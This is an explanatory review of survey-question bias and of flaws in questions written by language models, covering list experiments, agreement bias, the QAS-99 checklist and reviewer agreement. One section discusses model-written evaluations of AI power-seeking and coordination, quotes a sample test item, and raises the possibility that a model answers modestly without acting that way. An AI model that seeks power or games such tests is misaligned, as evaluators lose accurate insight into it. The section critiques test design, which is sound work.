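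The advantage of the last option is usually small. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys, each comparing the two possible orders of a pair of options. On average, an option gained 2.2 points by coming last. The gain was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first option gained significantly in 1.8%. The other experiments averaged 853 people, which gives a margin of error of almost 7 points on the difference between the two halves of the sample. Most could not have detected a 2-point effect, so their results do not prove that order had no effect.

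The preference for the last option was weakest among people with some college education, at only 0.6 points, compared with 2.9 among those who had not finished high school. It was stronger when questions were difficult, when options were written as full sentences, and when questions came late in a long interview. It almost vanished when the question sounded complete before the options came, as in "How do you feel about President Bill Clinton? Is he trustworthy or dangerous?" Some listeners probably form an answer during the pause and then take the first option that fits it. Holbrook and colleagues caution that these people may be taking as many shortcuts as anyone else, with the tendencies to choose the first and last options cancelling out.

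### Impression management and self-deception

Social desirability bias, unlike order effects, depends on people caring how their answers look. It has two forms. In impression management, a person knows the truth but tells the interviewer something more flattering. In self-deception, the person believes the flattering answer. Someone who says they would always tell a friend an unwelcome truth may be trying to impress the interviewer, or may have forgotten the times they kept quiet. The psychologist Delroy Paulhus designed a forty-item questionnaire to measure the two forms separately.

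Some researchers use social desirability questionnaires to adjust people's other answers, or to discard respondents who seem implausibly virtuous. This is risky in a study of values. A person who claims never to lie may be exaggerating or may be unusually honest, and gets the same score either way. Correcting for desirability would then remove some of the real differences in honesty that the survey was meant to measure.

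Impression management needs an audience. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, set out four conditions for a biased answer. The respondent must have a person or organisation in mind, believe that it could learn or guess the answer, believe that it prefers a particular answer, and expect some harm from giving another. The audience may be the interviewer, a spouse in the next room or the government. It may also be the respondent's own conscience, so their scheme also covers self-deception.

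*The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007), which deals with surveys of racial attitudes, proposes a similar rule. Social desirability biases answers only when respondents want approval, lack privacy and have a clear idea of which answer is desirable. By either account, a question on a sensitive subject need not produce biased answers, because respondents who don't know what the researcher wants to hear can't easily say it.

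### Checking answers against records

For some factual questions, researchers can measure the bias directly. In the first American National Election Study, 74% of the sample said they had voted in 1952, while official turnout was 63%. That gap doesn't show how many people lied, because voters may have been more willing to take part in the survey and some non-voters may have misremembered.

A better test compares each person's answers with that person's records. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, asked recent university graduates about creditable and embarrassing parts of their time at university, then checked the answers against the university's files. They randomly assigned each graduate to a human telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web questionnaire. Graduates admitted more on the web than to an interviewer,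 and their web answers were more accurate. Results for the automated telephone system fell in between.

The extra admissions could also have arisen if graduates with poor records were more willing to fill in a web form than to talk to a stranger. The files let the researchers separate who responded from how truthfully they answered.

Privacy reduces social desirability bias but does not eliminate it. Kalton and Schuman describe a record check on drunken driving that used randomised response, in which a chance device picks which of two questions the person answers and the interviewer never learns which. Respondents still underreported drunken driving by 35%, compared with an average of 48% for the other methods.

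Reported attitudes also seem to vary with privacy. ICMA's *Social Desirability Bias and Mode Effect* cites a Pew Research Center comparison in which satisfaction with family was 18 points higher by telephone than on the web, and the share who said that gay and lesbian people face a lot of discrimination was 14 points higher. ICMA, an association of local-government managers, attributes the gaps to social desirability. That is plausible, but people also tend to favour the last option when they hear a question and the first when they read it. There are also no records to check which group's answers were closer to the truth.

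### Hiding an answer in a count

A list experiment looks for impression management without using records. Researchers split the sample at random. One half gets a list of harmless items and reports how many apply, without saying which ones. The other half gets the same list plus a sensitive item. The two halves should be alike apart from the extra item, so:

share to whom the sensitive item applies = average count with it − average count without it

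Blair and colleagues illustrate this with a survey in Kenya after the 2007 election. The short list had four items, such as seeing campaign posters nearby and meeting a politician in person. For one group, the list also included "You received money from a party or politician." For another, it included the four items and one about voting for a party or politician because of a payment.

| People who reported | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 5 items | Average count |
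|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 1.73 |
| With "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 1.93 |
| With "voted because of money" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 1.96 |

Subtracting 1.73 from the other averages suggests that about 20% received money and 23% voted because of it. When interviewers asked directly, about as many people admitted receiving money, apparently without embarrassment, but far fewer admitted that it had influenced their vote.

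The method protects nearly everyone's privacy, because a person who reports three items could mean any three of the five. But the 12 people who reported all five revealed that they had received money, so a good list includes at least one item that hardly anyone would choose.

The Kenyan figures also show that this privacy makes estimates less precise. More people seem to have sold their vote than to have received money, which is impossible, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the contradiction means little. With 2,000 respondents, a typical list experiment has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question, and it would need 28,000 respondents to match the direct question's precision. The corrected figures in Blair and colleagues' later *Errata* show that a list experiment with 1,000 people gets closer to the truth on average only if the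 direct question is off by more than 5.6 points, or 3.9 points with 2,000 people.

### How large the bias usually is

Blair and colleagues also collected three decades of list experiments and compared them with direct questions on the same subjects. They analysed 264 experiments in which researchers had expected a bias. In the table, a minus sign means that the direct question gave a lower estimate than the list experiment.

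| Subject | Expected bias in direct answers | Average bias in points | 95% interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | Too few admit it | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Racial prejudice | Too few admit it | +4 | −2 to +9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Too few admit it | −1 | −7 to +4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Too few admit it | −1 | −8 to +6 | 16 |
| Voting | Too many claim it | +7 | −1 to +14 | 10 |
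| Support for authoritarian regimes | Too many claim it | +14 | +7 to +21 | 21 |

They conclude that the bias is usually below 10 points and in some areas close to zero. The low figures for prejudice surprised them, since prejudice is a standard example of something people hide. The largest average bias comes from authoritarian countries, where the wrong answer can bring harassment or prison. Most value questions about AI carry no such threat, so a few points is a more sensible first guess for their bias than 14.

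Bias varies widely around these averages. For prejudice about sexual orientation, the average is near zero, but the range that should contain 95% of true biases runs from −22 to +20. A researcher therefore can't assume that a new question is free of bias. The averages are probably too high for survey questions in general, because researchers rarely run list experiments on topics they don't consider sensitive.

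A list experiment can't detect self-deception, because people who sincerely believe they have no prejudice will leave it out of their count. The method can therefore miss the form of social desirability bias that may matter most for values, since people often care about seeing themselves as honest or fair.

Blair and colleagues attribute at most a small part of the known overreporting of voting to the topic's sensitivity, and the rest to memory failures. But their best estimate of the effect of sensitivity is 7 points, more than half the size of the 11-point gap in 1952, and the interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion.

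### Why value questions are harder to check

When researchers have no records to check answers to a factual question, they often rely on what earlier record checks found. Kalton and Schuman explain that because such checks have shown that people overstate creditable behaviour, researchers may treat the wording that produces the lowest figure as the best. Researchers have no earlier record checks to rely on for values. If fewer people endorse honesty on a web form than to an interviewer, the web answers may be more candid or just more careless.

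A list experiment does not need a record, but it assumes that each person has a single true answer to hide. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the idea of a bias no longer makes sense when people hold no definite attitude. Someone who is still working out what an AI system should do for a dying patient does not yet have a true answer to hide.

The direction of the bias is also harder to guess for questions about values, because groups disagree about which answer is desirable. Almost everyone agrees that voting looks better than not voting. But when asked "Should an AI system tell a religious user that it sees no evidence for miracles?", some respondents will think honesty makes the better impression, and others will think respect does. Experiments have also found that answers change with an interviewer's race, sex or apparent religiosity.

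A small average bias in a survey gives little reassurance about differences between groups. Suppose that 60% of each of two equally large groups really favour telling the user. The survey records 68% in the first group, where honesty looks good, and 52% in the second, where respect looks good. The overall result is still correct at 60%, but the survey shows a 16-point disagreement between groups that agree. If both groups had overstated their support by 8 points, the comparison would have been correct even though the total was 8 points too high. A list experiment rarely helps, because with 2,000 people it can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points.

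### What randomising the order does

Randomising is much cheaper than a list experiment, but it deals only with order effects. It gives each answer option the same chance of the favoured position, which prevents "good manners" from being chosen more often than "consideration" just because it is at the top of the card. Researchers can also measure the order effect by comparing people who saw different orders. Anthropic's interviews don't allow this comparison because hopes always came before fears. Holbrook and colleagues recommend routinely rotating the options, and noted in 2007 that most survey organisations other than Gallup did not.

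But randomising the order of the options only averages the effect. Suppose that 80% of people prefer option A to option B, and that a fifth of respondents, whatever their preference, choose the first option they see. If A is always first, 84% of respondents choose it. If A is always second, 64% do. Randomising gives 74%, which is still 6 points too low, because the respondents who choose by position now divide evenly between the options. The more of these respondents a group contains, the more evenly split it will look. Their answers also remain in the dataset, which matters to anyone who uses individual answers, for example to train a model.

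Question order can make even the average hard to interpret. In the abortion experiment, half the sample heard the general question first and half heard it second, and pooling them gives about 54% support. No group heard a neutral version that produced that figure. If the specific question changes what people take the general one to mean, the pooled figure combines answers to two different questions. It would be better to specify the circumstances in the general question, or to use one order throughout and state it. A researcher who does randomise the order should publish the 61% and the 48% alongside the average, because only one order produced a majority in favour.

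## What faults appear in questions written by language models

The evidence so far on agreement bias, leading wording, order effects and social desirability comes from questions that people wrote. Language models were presumably trained on many of the same questionnaires, so they could easily repeat the same faults. But they could also follow a list of rules more consistently than a hurried human writer. Researchers have mostly examined the text of model-written questions. Some have asked people to rate the questions, but very few have asked people to answer them.

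### The effect of the prompt

For *AI for Survey Design*, Anna Fuchs, Anna-Carolina Haensch and Wiebke Weber gave each of five models 180 writing tasks, covering 15 concepts in each of four subject areas with three styles of prompt. Zero-shot prompts just made the request, role prompts also told the model who to be, and chain-of-thought prompts had it reason in steps. Nearly a third of the 900 items were invalid, leaving 612 valid ones. The invalid items came mainly from a small open GPT model and the smaller of two Llama models. These two must still have produced at least 72 valid items between them, since the other three models wrote only 540 items in total.

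The team scored the items with the Survey Quality Predictor, which predicts from a question's form and wording how well it will measure a concept. Survey questions usually score between 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.58. The team stated its conclusion in the title of its poster, *LLMs generate survey questions with quality comparable to those used in practice*. Chain-of-thought prompts produced the best items. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama model reached similar quality, but the Llama model's items varied more.

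These scores are predictions, and each applies to a single question, so ten statements could all score well even if agreeing with each one counted towards the same value.

The style of prompt also affected whether items had an introduction. Chain-of-thought prompts produced one for 90% of items, role prompts for 33% and zero-shot prompts for 12%. An introduction can help, as in Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiment, where explaining an unfamiliar issue removed the context effect. It can also slant a question, for example by mentioning only the dangers of letting AI systems overrule people. A researcher who changes the prompt halfway through a project may unintentionally change the context in which people answer.

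The GPT models also used five-option scales clearly more often than scales of other lengths. This causes problems when the results have to match an older survey that used four or seven options, though it isn't a fault in itself. Some questions, such as who should have the final say over an adult's medical treatment, don't suit a scale at all.

Single words in a prompt can also affect the questions a model writes. *They May Be Large, But Should They Be In Charge?* (Buskirk, 2025) describes experiments by Buskirk, Adam Eck and Jerry Timbrook on prompts for ChatGPT. The prompts varied in whether they included the word "survey" and whether they asked for "response options", "answer choices" or neither. The second variation changed how often ChatGPT addressed the question to the respondent. When the researchers wanted to know how much adults earn, ChatGPT once asked for the median annual income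 in the United States, which tests people's knowledge of statistics. The two sets of keywords explained about 36% of the variation in whether ChatGPT asked one question at a time, and the topic explained about 30%.

Buskirk (2025), in *Prompted for a Discussion About Prompt Engineering*, notes that an incomplete prompt can produce quiz or essay questions instead of survey questions. For a value question, that could introduce a presupposition. A request for "a question about AI and autonomy" might well produce "Why is it important for AI systems to respect autonomy?" Buskirk recommends that researchers publish their prompts along with the date and model version. This would also help anyone reporting faults, because a fault that appears with one prompt may disappear with another.

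### Ratings of bias

Adhikari, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, asked people whether questions were biased. A model wrote statements about political trust, for example that the US Congress "acts in the best interests of the citizens". Models then played 50 respondents in a simulated pilot study, and a reviewer model suggested changes to ten statements. Finally, 238 participants in the United States and 13 European experts rated the original and revised statements, both of which were model writing.

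Only the South African part of the study included human-written questions. There, 118 people rated standard questions on climate change and versions that the model had adapted for South Africa. The comparison covered five questions because the model did not change the other 25. All ratings ran from 1 to 5, and a higher bias rating means that people saw more bias.

| Raters | Version | Clarity | Bias |
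|---|---|---|---|
| US participants | Model's original | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| US participants | Model's revision | 2.86 | 3.48 |
| Experts | Model's original | 3.61 | 2.83 |
| Experts | Model's revision | 2.95 | 3.13 |
| South African participants | Standard question | 3.87 | 2.58 |
| South African participants | Model's adaptation | 3.97 | 2.51 |

The South African raters saw slightly less bias in the adapted questions, but the difference was only about 7% of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The experts preferred the model's first attempts to its revisions. One expert complained that the revisions asked about two things at once, a kind of fault the reviewer model was meant to find. For example, a statement about the integrity of Congress became one about its "ethical standards and transparency".

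These participants rated how biased the questions seemed but did not answer them. Measuring bias requires comparing answers from people who saw different wordings, and a wording's effect on answers can easily differ from readers' impressions of it. Few readers would call "forbid" a biased word, yet it changed answers substantially in Rugg's experiment. Readers may also overlook a presupposition they share. Conversely, someone who distrusts Congress may call a statement in its favour biased because they think it is false, which could be one reason why the US participants rated both versions above the midpoint for bias.

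Agreement bias is especially hard to rate because even a normally worded question can cause it. The risk depends on whether the other statements in the set balance that question.

### Statements that all point the same way

The political-trust statements that Adhikari and colleagues give as their main examples are all favourable to Congress or the government, so agreeing always counts as trust. The revisions made some of them more cautious but reversed none. If 25% of people really accept each statement and agreement bias is at its usual level of 10%, then 32.5% will say they agree, by the formula given earlier. Averaging several such statements doesn't remove this error, but using a balanced set would largely cancel it.

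ACT's *Generating SE Skill Items* (2024) compared items written by ChatGPT and by people for a test of social and emotional skills. ChatGPT wrote no reversed items, while the human writers wrote some, such as "I often have intense emotions", where agreement indicates low emotional stability. ChatGPT also wrote double-barrelled items, which ask about two things at once. One of its items on emotional stability combines handling stress calmly with finishing tasks efficiently, although many calm people are not efficient.

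ChatGPT's statements tend to make anyone who agrees with them look good. Rejecting "I value harmony and cooperation" means admitting to something unattractive. This invites social desirability bias as well as agreement bias. ACT wanted some of the items for a forced-choice test, where the lack of reverse-keyed items would do less harm than in a list of agree/disagree items.

A model can also write dozens of statements with little variety. In *Prompt Engineering for Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, Russell-Lasalandra and Golino (2026) had four models write personality items in batches of at least 60, then used software to remove items too similar in meaning. With a basic prompt and the lowest setting for randomness, GPT-5.1 produced an average of 41 redundant items per batch, about two-thirds of the total. Showing the model everything it had already written and telling it not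 to repeat or rephrase any of it cut GPT-5.1's redundant items from 35.9 to 2.3, averaged over all the randomness settings. Adding examples or an expert role without that list made little consistent difference.

The study had no human respondents and did not test for wording bias, but redundancy among items affects how far wording errors can cancel out. Suppose each item's wording shifts answers up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If 60 items have independent errors, the average error has a standard deviation of about 1 point (8/√60). If 41 of them repeat the rest, it is closer to 2 points (8/√19). Using more varied items does not reduce a shift that all the items share.

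Telling a model not to repeat itself may make it less likely to write reversed items, since a reversed item reuses the original's content. Russell-Lasalandra and Golino did not test this, but some of their prompts included ten example items, with one in each direction for every trait. Including such examples is a sensible precaution for value questions too.

### Tests written for other models

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write tests of how other models behave. One collection covers 16 supposed tendencies of advanced AI, such as a desire for power or a willingness to coordinate with other AIs. It has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions, and people wrote roughly a third of them.

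For the rest, the researchers described the tendency to a model, gave it some examples and asked for one new question with two answers. In a second request, they had a model decide which answer revealed the tendency, and crowdworkers spot-checked the results. They could then report how often a model chose the revealing answer. This figure depends on whether both answers are reasonable and whether the correct one is marked as revealing, so a fault in the options matters as much as one in the question.

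*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 paper from a research training programme, re-examined the collection. If the human-written and model-written questions measure the same tendency equally well, a model should score about the same on both. The scores differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

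The post also reports that two categories, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, had completely inverted answer keys. If the 88% comes from an inverted key, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer only 12% of the time. Results from the two sets of questions would still differ by 13 points, but in the opposite direction. The problem extends beyond these two categories, since the differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories.

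Some of the disagreement arose because the two original sets differed in topic as well as wording. When a newer model wrote replacement questions, the gap shrank to two or three points, but only after the researchers told it to cover the topics the human writers had chosen. These results come from models' answers, so they don't show that people would respond differently to the two sets.

Other faults are visible in the text. Some model-written items contained no question, and others appeared more than ten times. A few answer options contained hints such as "(PICK THIS)". The human-written questions had problems too. A model acting as judge gave them an average score of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. A model's scores are weak evidence of quality, but the researchers' own spot checks broadly agreed with them. The researchers warn against treating human-written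 questions as a gold standard.

The improved method discards questions that score below 7, but one of the examples written to guide the question-writing model still has leading wording. It offers the model answering the question a chance to head the editing committee for a new version of the Bible, and the refusal reads, "I should not have that much power and responsibility." That wording makes it almost explicit that the question is about seeking power. A model that has learned to sound modest could easily choose the refusal, whether or not it would accept a real offer.

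### How GPT-4 wrote a set of moral dilemmas

Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) built the questions in *DailyDilemmas* more carefully. They started with short descriptions of everyday actions from an existing dataset, such as eating food one doesn't like, and chose actions on which people were likely to disagree. For each action, GPT-4 wrote a sentence of background, a sentence that created a conflict, and a question. It then described a bad outcome of each choice, listed the people affected and named the values at stake for them. This produced over 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and took 80 from each, 1,360 in all.

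The prompt required GPT-4 to begin each question with "Do", "Does", "Should" or "Would" so that there would be only two possible actions. Its instructions called for a question about two actions, but the template at the end contradicted them by calling for a question about "one action only". The published examples include both kinds. One asks whether to attend a school meeting or work late. Another, about an employee whose company is hiding a drug's side effects, asks, "Should you risk your job and stability to expose the truth?" It doesn't mention the option of keeping quiet. "Yes" is the first answer that comes to mind and the heroic one, though the word "risk" favors "no".

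A question can name both actions and still favour one. In the dilemma about food, a guest can "force yourself to eat" a friend's cooking or "honestly admit" to disliking it. Both phrases favour honesty, although the question also gives a kind reason for eating. This could affect the results, because truthfulness accounts for more than half of the values that the researchers could match to Aristotle's virtues. If GPT-4 regularly worded questions in favour of honesty, the dataset would overstate how much respondents prefer it, but a handful of examples can't establish that it did.

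The researchers attribute the mix of values to GPT-4's preferences. But the starting actions came from Reddit posts, so some of the emphasis on honesty may reflect what Reddit users argue about.

To check that the dilemmas were realistic, the researchers took 30 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They compared each post with the three most similar dilemmas and judged about half of these dilemmas to be similar to the post. In five closely matching cases, about 60% of the values GPT-4 had named also appeared in readers' comments. A realistic dilemma can still have leading wording, and the study did not ask people to answer different versions.

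### When people answer both kinds of question

No study appears to have randomly assigned people to human-written or model-written questions about the same value and compared their answers. In the closest study, *From Prompt to Practice*, 140 American students answered established scales for self-esteem and right-wing authoritarianism alongside new ones written by GPT-4 Turbo. Authoritarianism is close to a value, since its scales cover obedience, convention and hostility to outsiders. The researchers used the model's items without editing them.

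The new scales did well by the usual standards. People who scored high on one self-esteem scale also scored high on the other, and the same was true of the full authoritarianism scales, though the two measures of conventionalism agreed less closely. Average self-esteem scores did not differ, but the comparison used "standardized" scales. If this means the researchers set each scale's average to zero, the averages had to match, and the test couldn't have detected a shift caused by wording.

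GPT-4 Turbo's self-esteem scale also had higher internal consistency, meaning that each person's answers to its items were more alike. This may not be an advantage, because agreement bias can have the same effect. The human-written scale has five positive and five negative items, and the students' answers separated into those two groups, while the new scale's items formed a single group. If those items are all worded in the same direction, a person who tends to agree will agree with all of them and appear consistent.

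The size of this effect depends on how much each source contributes to the variation in answers. Suppose that the attitude accounts for 30% of the variation in answers to each item, a personal tendency to agree for 10%, and chance for 60%. In the total score for ten items, the attitude contributes 30 units of variation and chance contributes 6. The tendency to agree contributes 10 if all the items are worded in the same direction, but nothing if half are reversed, because it then cancels out.

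| Ten-item scale | Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | Share of variation in the total that reflects the attitude |
|---|---|---|
| All items in one direction | 0.87 | 65% (30/46) |
| Five items reversed | 0.80 | 83% (30/36) |

The one-directional scale scores better on the standard measure of consistency but is worse. This example doesn't prove that GPT-4 Turbo's scale was worse, but it shows that high consistency doesn't rule out agreement bias.

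Other studies have relied on similar measures. Barends and de Vries, in *Developing and Improving Personality Inventories Using Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared a 24-item personality test from ChatGPT with a human-written one on consistency and on correlations with other scales, including authoritarianism. In *A Pilot Study on AI-Based Scale Development for Subjective Topics*, 227 students answered ChatGPT's items on censorship, a values topic. Their answers fitted two or three groups of items better than the five ChatGPT had proposed. These checks are useful for a new scale, but they wouldn't detect a wording error that raises everyone's answers equally.

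### Where the faults might come from

One likely source of these biases is the questionnaires that models learned from. In *From Prompt to Practice*, the first authoritarianism item from GPT-4 Turbo was nearly identical to an item in two published scales, and many others were similar in meaning to existing items. This is direct evidence of copying, but the idea that copying explains the biases is still conjecture. The best-known human scales often include reversed items, so a model that copied them faithfully would have written some for ACT. Perhaps models pick up the style of individual items more readily than the design of a whole set.

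A second possible cause is preference training, in which developers reward a model for responses that people rate highly. Earlier research cited by Chiu, Jiang and Choi suggests that such training can teach a model to go along with a user's beliefs in its answers. The same tendency might lead it to write friendly questions that are easy to say yes to. Researchers could test this conjecture directly by giving the same prompts to a model before and after preference training and counting the reversed items, loaded terms and requests for agreement in each set of questions.

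The third possible cause is the request itself. The experiments on introductions and on the words "response options" show that prompts change a question's format, and format alone can create a risk of bias. Adhikari and colleagues, for example, asked for statements that people could rate, in the style of an existing survey, so the model's use of that format was at least partly due to the request. Zhang and colleagues also showed that models will slant questions when asked to.

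A request might slant questions by accident, but this is still a conjecture. The prompt for the power-seeking questions began by explaining that AI systems should not seek power and that doing so could harm people. This reveals which answer the requester hopes for, and the options the model writes may reflect it. A request for "questions showing how much people value autonomy" could cause the same problem. Researchers could easily compare that request with a neutral one, since they could see a difference in the wording without having anyone answer the questions.

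### Is the bias systematic?

A fault is systematic if it recurs across many questions and tends to push answers in the same direction. The evidence that faults are systematic is stronger for some than for others.

| Fault | Evidence from the wording | Evidence from people's answers | Is it systematic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement bias | No reversed items from ChatGPT in ACT's comparison; one-directional statements about political trust | No estimate for model-written questions | Probably, in sets of statements |
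| Leading wording | Loaded terms and lopsided options in individual questions | No comparison of wordings | It occurs, but a consistent direction is unproven |
| Order effects | No study of the orders that models choose | None | Unknown |
| Social desirability bias | Flattering self-descriptions in ACT's examples | None | Plausible for self-descriptions, unknown for other value questions |

The conclusion about agreement bias is based on two small sets of items, but experiments on human-written statements make it more credible, since people have no obvious reason to respond differently when a model wrote the statement. The size of the effect could still differ, because a model's long, double-barrelled statements may confuse people and encourage shortcuts, while its clearer ones may do the opposite.

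Leading wording is harder to judge because its effects can cancel out across questions. If a model's wording favours honesty in one dilemma and loyalty in the next, it adds noise to the overall results, though it still distorts the answers to each question. To find a systematic lean, researchers would need to record which side the wording favours in a large random sample of questions, without knowing which model or person wrote them. The worst examples, which critics naturally pick out, can't establish how common such questions are.

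These conclusions also need updating as models change. Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and an unreleased 2022 model wrote the power-seeking questions. Newer models may write better sets without being prompted to. A researcher can check within minutes whether a new model includes reversed items.

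## Reviewing the wording before anyone answers

The cheapest check on a set of model-written questions is a text review, which compares each question with a list of known faults and needs no respondents. The work goes in this order:

1. Save the prompt, the model version, the date and every draft, including the rejected ones.
2. Draw a random sample of the questions.
3. Code each one against a fixed list of faults.
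4. Have two reviewers do this independently.
5. Settle their disagreements, but keep the original codes.
6. Revise the faulty questions and code the new versions.

### Records and sampling

Researchers usually discard some of what a model writes. If they save only the items they keep, nobody can tell later whether a one-sided set came from the model or from the editing. Suppose a model writes 40 reversed items and an editor throws out 35 because they sound clumsy. Without the drafts, it will look as if the model wrote only five.

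Reviewers can check every question in a set of a few dozen, but they need to sample from a larger collection. In *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026), experts took about 15 minutes per question with the checklist described below. At that pace, 3,000 questions would take 750 hours and a random sample of 200 would take 50. If the reviewers flag 10% of the 200, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points. If they don't find a particular fault in the sample, its true rate is probably below 1.5%, provided they would have recognised it.

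When a collection has categories, reviewers should sample from each one, because a single mistake can spoil a whole category, as the inverted answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking did. Reviewers should also code the questions before they see the prompt or learn who wrote them. A reviewer who has just read in a prompt that AI systems should not seek power may notice a slant they would otherwise have missed, or imagine one.

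### The Question Appraisal System

*Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (Willis and Lessler, 1999) sets out a widely used list of faults, based on a system for reviewing a US health survey. The list has 27 yes-or-no decisions in eight steps. The reviewer makes every decision for every question and writes down the reason for each "yes". The last column applies the list to the running example, "Do you agree that AI systems should always respect people's autonomy?"

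| Step | Decisions | What the reviewer looks for | In the autonomy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 3 | Text that interviewers may read out differently | No fault |
| Instructions | 2 | Conflicting or complicated instructions | No fault |
| Clarity | 4 | Awkward wording, technical terms, vagueness, unclear time periods | "Autonomy" is a technical term; "respect" could mean obeying or just not interfering |
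| Assumptions | 3 | False assumptions about the respondent, varying behaviour treated as constant, two questions in one | No clear fault |
| Knowledge and memory | 4 | Facts people don't know or remember, opinions they may not have, hard calculations | Many people may have no opinion yet |
| Sensitivity and bias | 3 | Sensitive topics, sensitive wording, an implied acceptable answer | "Do you agree" implies that "yes" is acceptable |
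| Response categories | 7 | Unsuitable open questions; mismatched, technical, vague, overlapping, missing or badly ordered options | No option for "it depends" or "no opinion" |
| Other | 1 | Anything else | Nearly everyone may say yes, so the answers would not tell people apart |

That makes six faults, two of them under clarity, though another reviewer could reasonably count more or fewer. Willis and Lessler tell reviewers to be strict, because each fault they miss is a lost chance to improve the wording. They compare the codes to a series of fishing nets, so it matters little which one catches a problem. They also warn that no question is perfect, so a flag alone is a poor reason to drop a question.

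The evidence on whether the list works is mostly favourable. Roberts and colleagues cite a comparison in which it found more problems than informal expert review or interviews that tested people's understanding. The researchers who ran that comparison cautioned that the list's low threshold for flagging problems might produce many false alarms. In other studies, similar checklists predicted problems in real surveys less well than expert review did.

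### What the list misses in value questions

QAS-99 has no code for the agree/disagree format. Willis and Lessler criticise "Do you agree that cigarette smoking can cause cancer?" for implying an acceptable answer, but their replacement still has people say whether they agree, disagree or have no opinion about the statement "Cigarette smoking can cause cancer." This makes it easier to disagree, but people can still agree out of habit.

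The code for sensitive wording applies only when the topic itself is sensitive, so a reviewer who follows it literally might not flag "meddle" in a question about medical advice. The code for false assumptions covers the respondent's own circumstances, so it may miss a question that assumes AI systems erode autonomy. One-sided reasons have no code, although they can have a very large effect on answers. *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias* (Kaufman, 2018) cites an experiment in which 85% of people would let a hate group hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

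A reviewer of value questions should therefore add some codes and record which answer each fault favours:

| Added code | In the autonomy question | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Request for assent | "Do you agree that" | Yes |
| Loaded term | "Respect" | Yes |
| One-sided reason | None | – |
| Presupposition about the subject | None | – |
| Missing competing value | No mention of safety or of other people | Yes |
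| Absolute word | "Always" | No |

The direction of each fault's bias matters because faults can offset one another. "Always" gives a careful reader a reason to answer "no", while the other faults favour "yes", and counting the faults can't show which effect would be stronger.

### How far reviewers agree

Roberts and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest test of whether different reviewers reach the same decisions with QAS-99. They used 118 draft questions that master's students had written for a course on questionnaire design and then reviewed themselves. An expert, one of the paper's authors, also reviewed all 118, as did GPT-4, which received the QAS-99 instructions but no examples of faulty questions. Out of 27 possible problems per question, GPT-4 flagged an average of 3.5, the students 6.3 and the expert 12.1.

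Two more experts, also authors, reviewed a subset of 30 questions. All three experts have over twenty years' experience, but they found averages of 11.3, 7.3 and 10.6 problems per question in this subset. Any two of them agreed on 71% to 73% of the decisions. Roberts and colleagues therefore do not treat the first expert's codes as the truth. She called 110 of the 118 questions vague, and they say that her high rate of flagging problems "may include substantial unsubstantiated over-flagging".

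Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two reviewers who rarely flag anything will agree on most decisions even if they never find the same fault. The middle column of this table shows the agreement expected if each reviewer flagged at random at their own overall rate.

| Pair, all 118 questions | Expected by chance | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and students | 70% | 74% |
| GPT-4 and first expert | 54% | 63% |
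| Students and first expert | 53% | 64% |

These chance figures are rough, since some codes are flagged much more often than others. Still, they cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that models detect problems more like novices than like experts. GPT-4 and the students agreed most often, but largely because both flagged few problems.

Roberts and colleagues also report a corrected measure, Gwet's AC1:

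AC1 = (agreement − *e*) / (1 − *e*), with *e* = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of decisions that the two reviewers flag. AC1 was 0.62 for GPT-4 and the students, and 0.36 for GPT-4 and the expert. But AC1 also overstates agreement when flags are rare. Two reviewers who each flag 10% of decisions at random will agree 82% of the time and have an AC1 of 0.78. An audit should also report how many of each reviewer's flags the other reviewer also raised.

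To settle a dispute, the two reviewers compare notes and look for a wording that satisfies both, even if they don't agree on which code applies. If they still disagree about whether a fault exists, it is better to mark the question as disputed and give it priority when testing wordings on people. A third reviewer can break the tie, but a vote among three people is weak evidence when experts differ this much.

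### A language model as reviewer

GPT-4 was much faster than the experts, taking less than a minute per question, but it was weak at detecting the faults that can push answers in one direction. For five such risks, the table shows how many cases the first expert flagged and how many of those the others also flagged.

| Risk of bias | First expert | Students also flagged | GPT-4 also flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
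| Hard to recall | 52 | 29 | 16 |
| Hard to calculate | 28 | 17 | 12 |
| Sensitive content | 53 | 26 | 21 |
| Sensitive wording | 38 | 15 | 2 |
| Socially acceptable answer implied | 70 | 33 | 0 |

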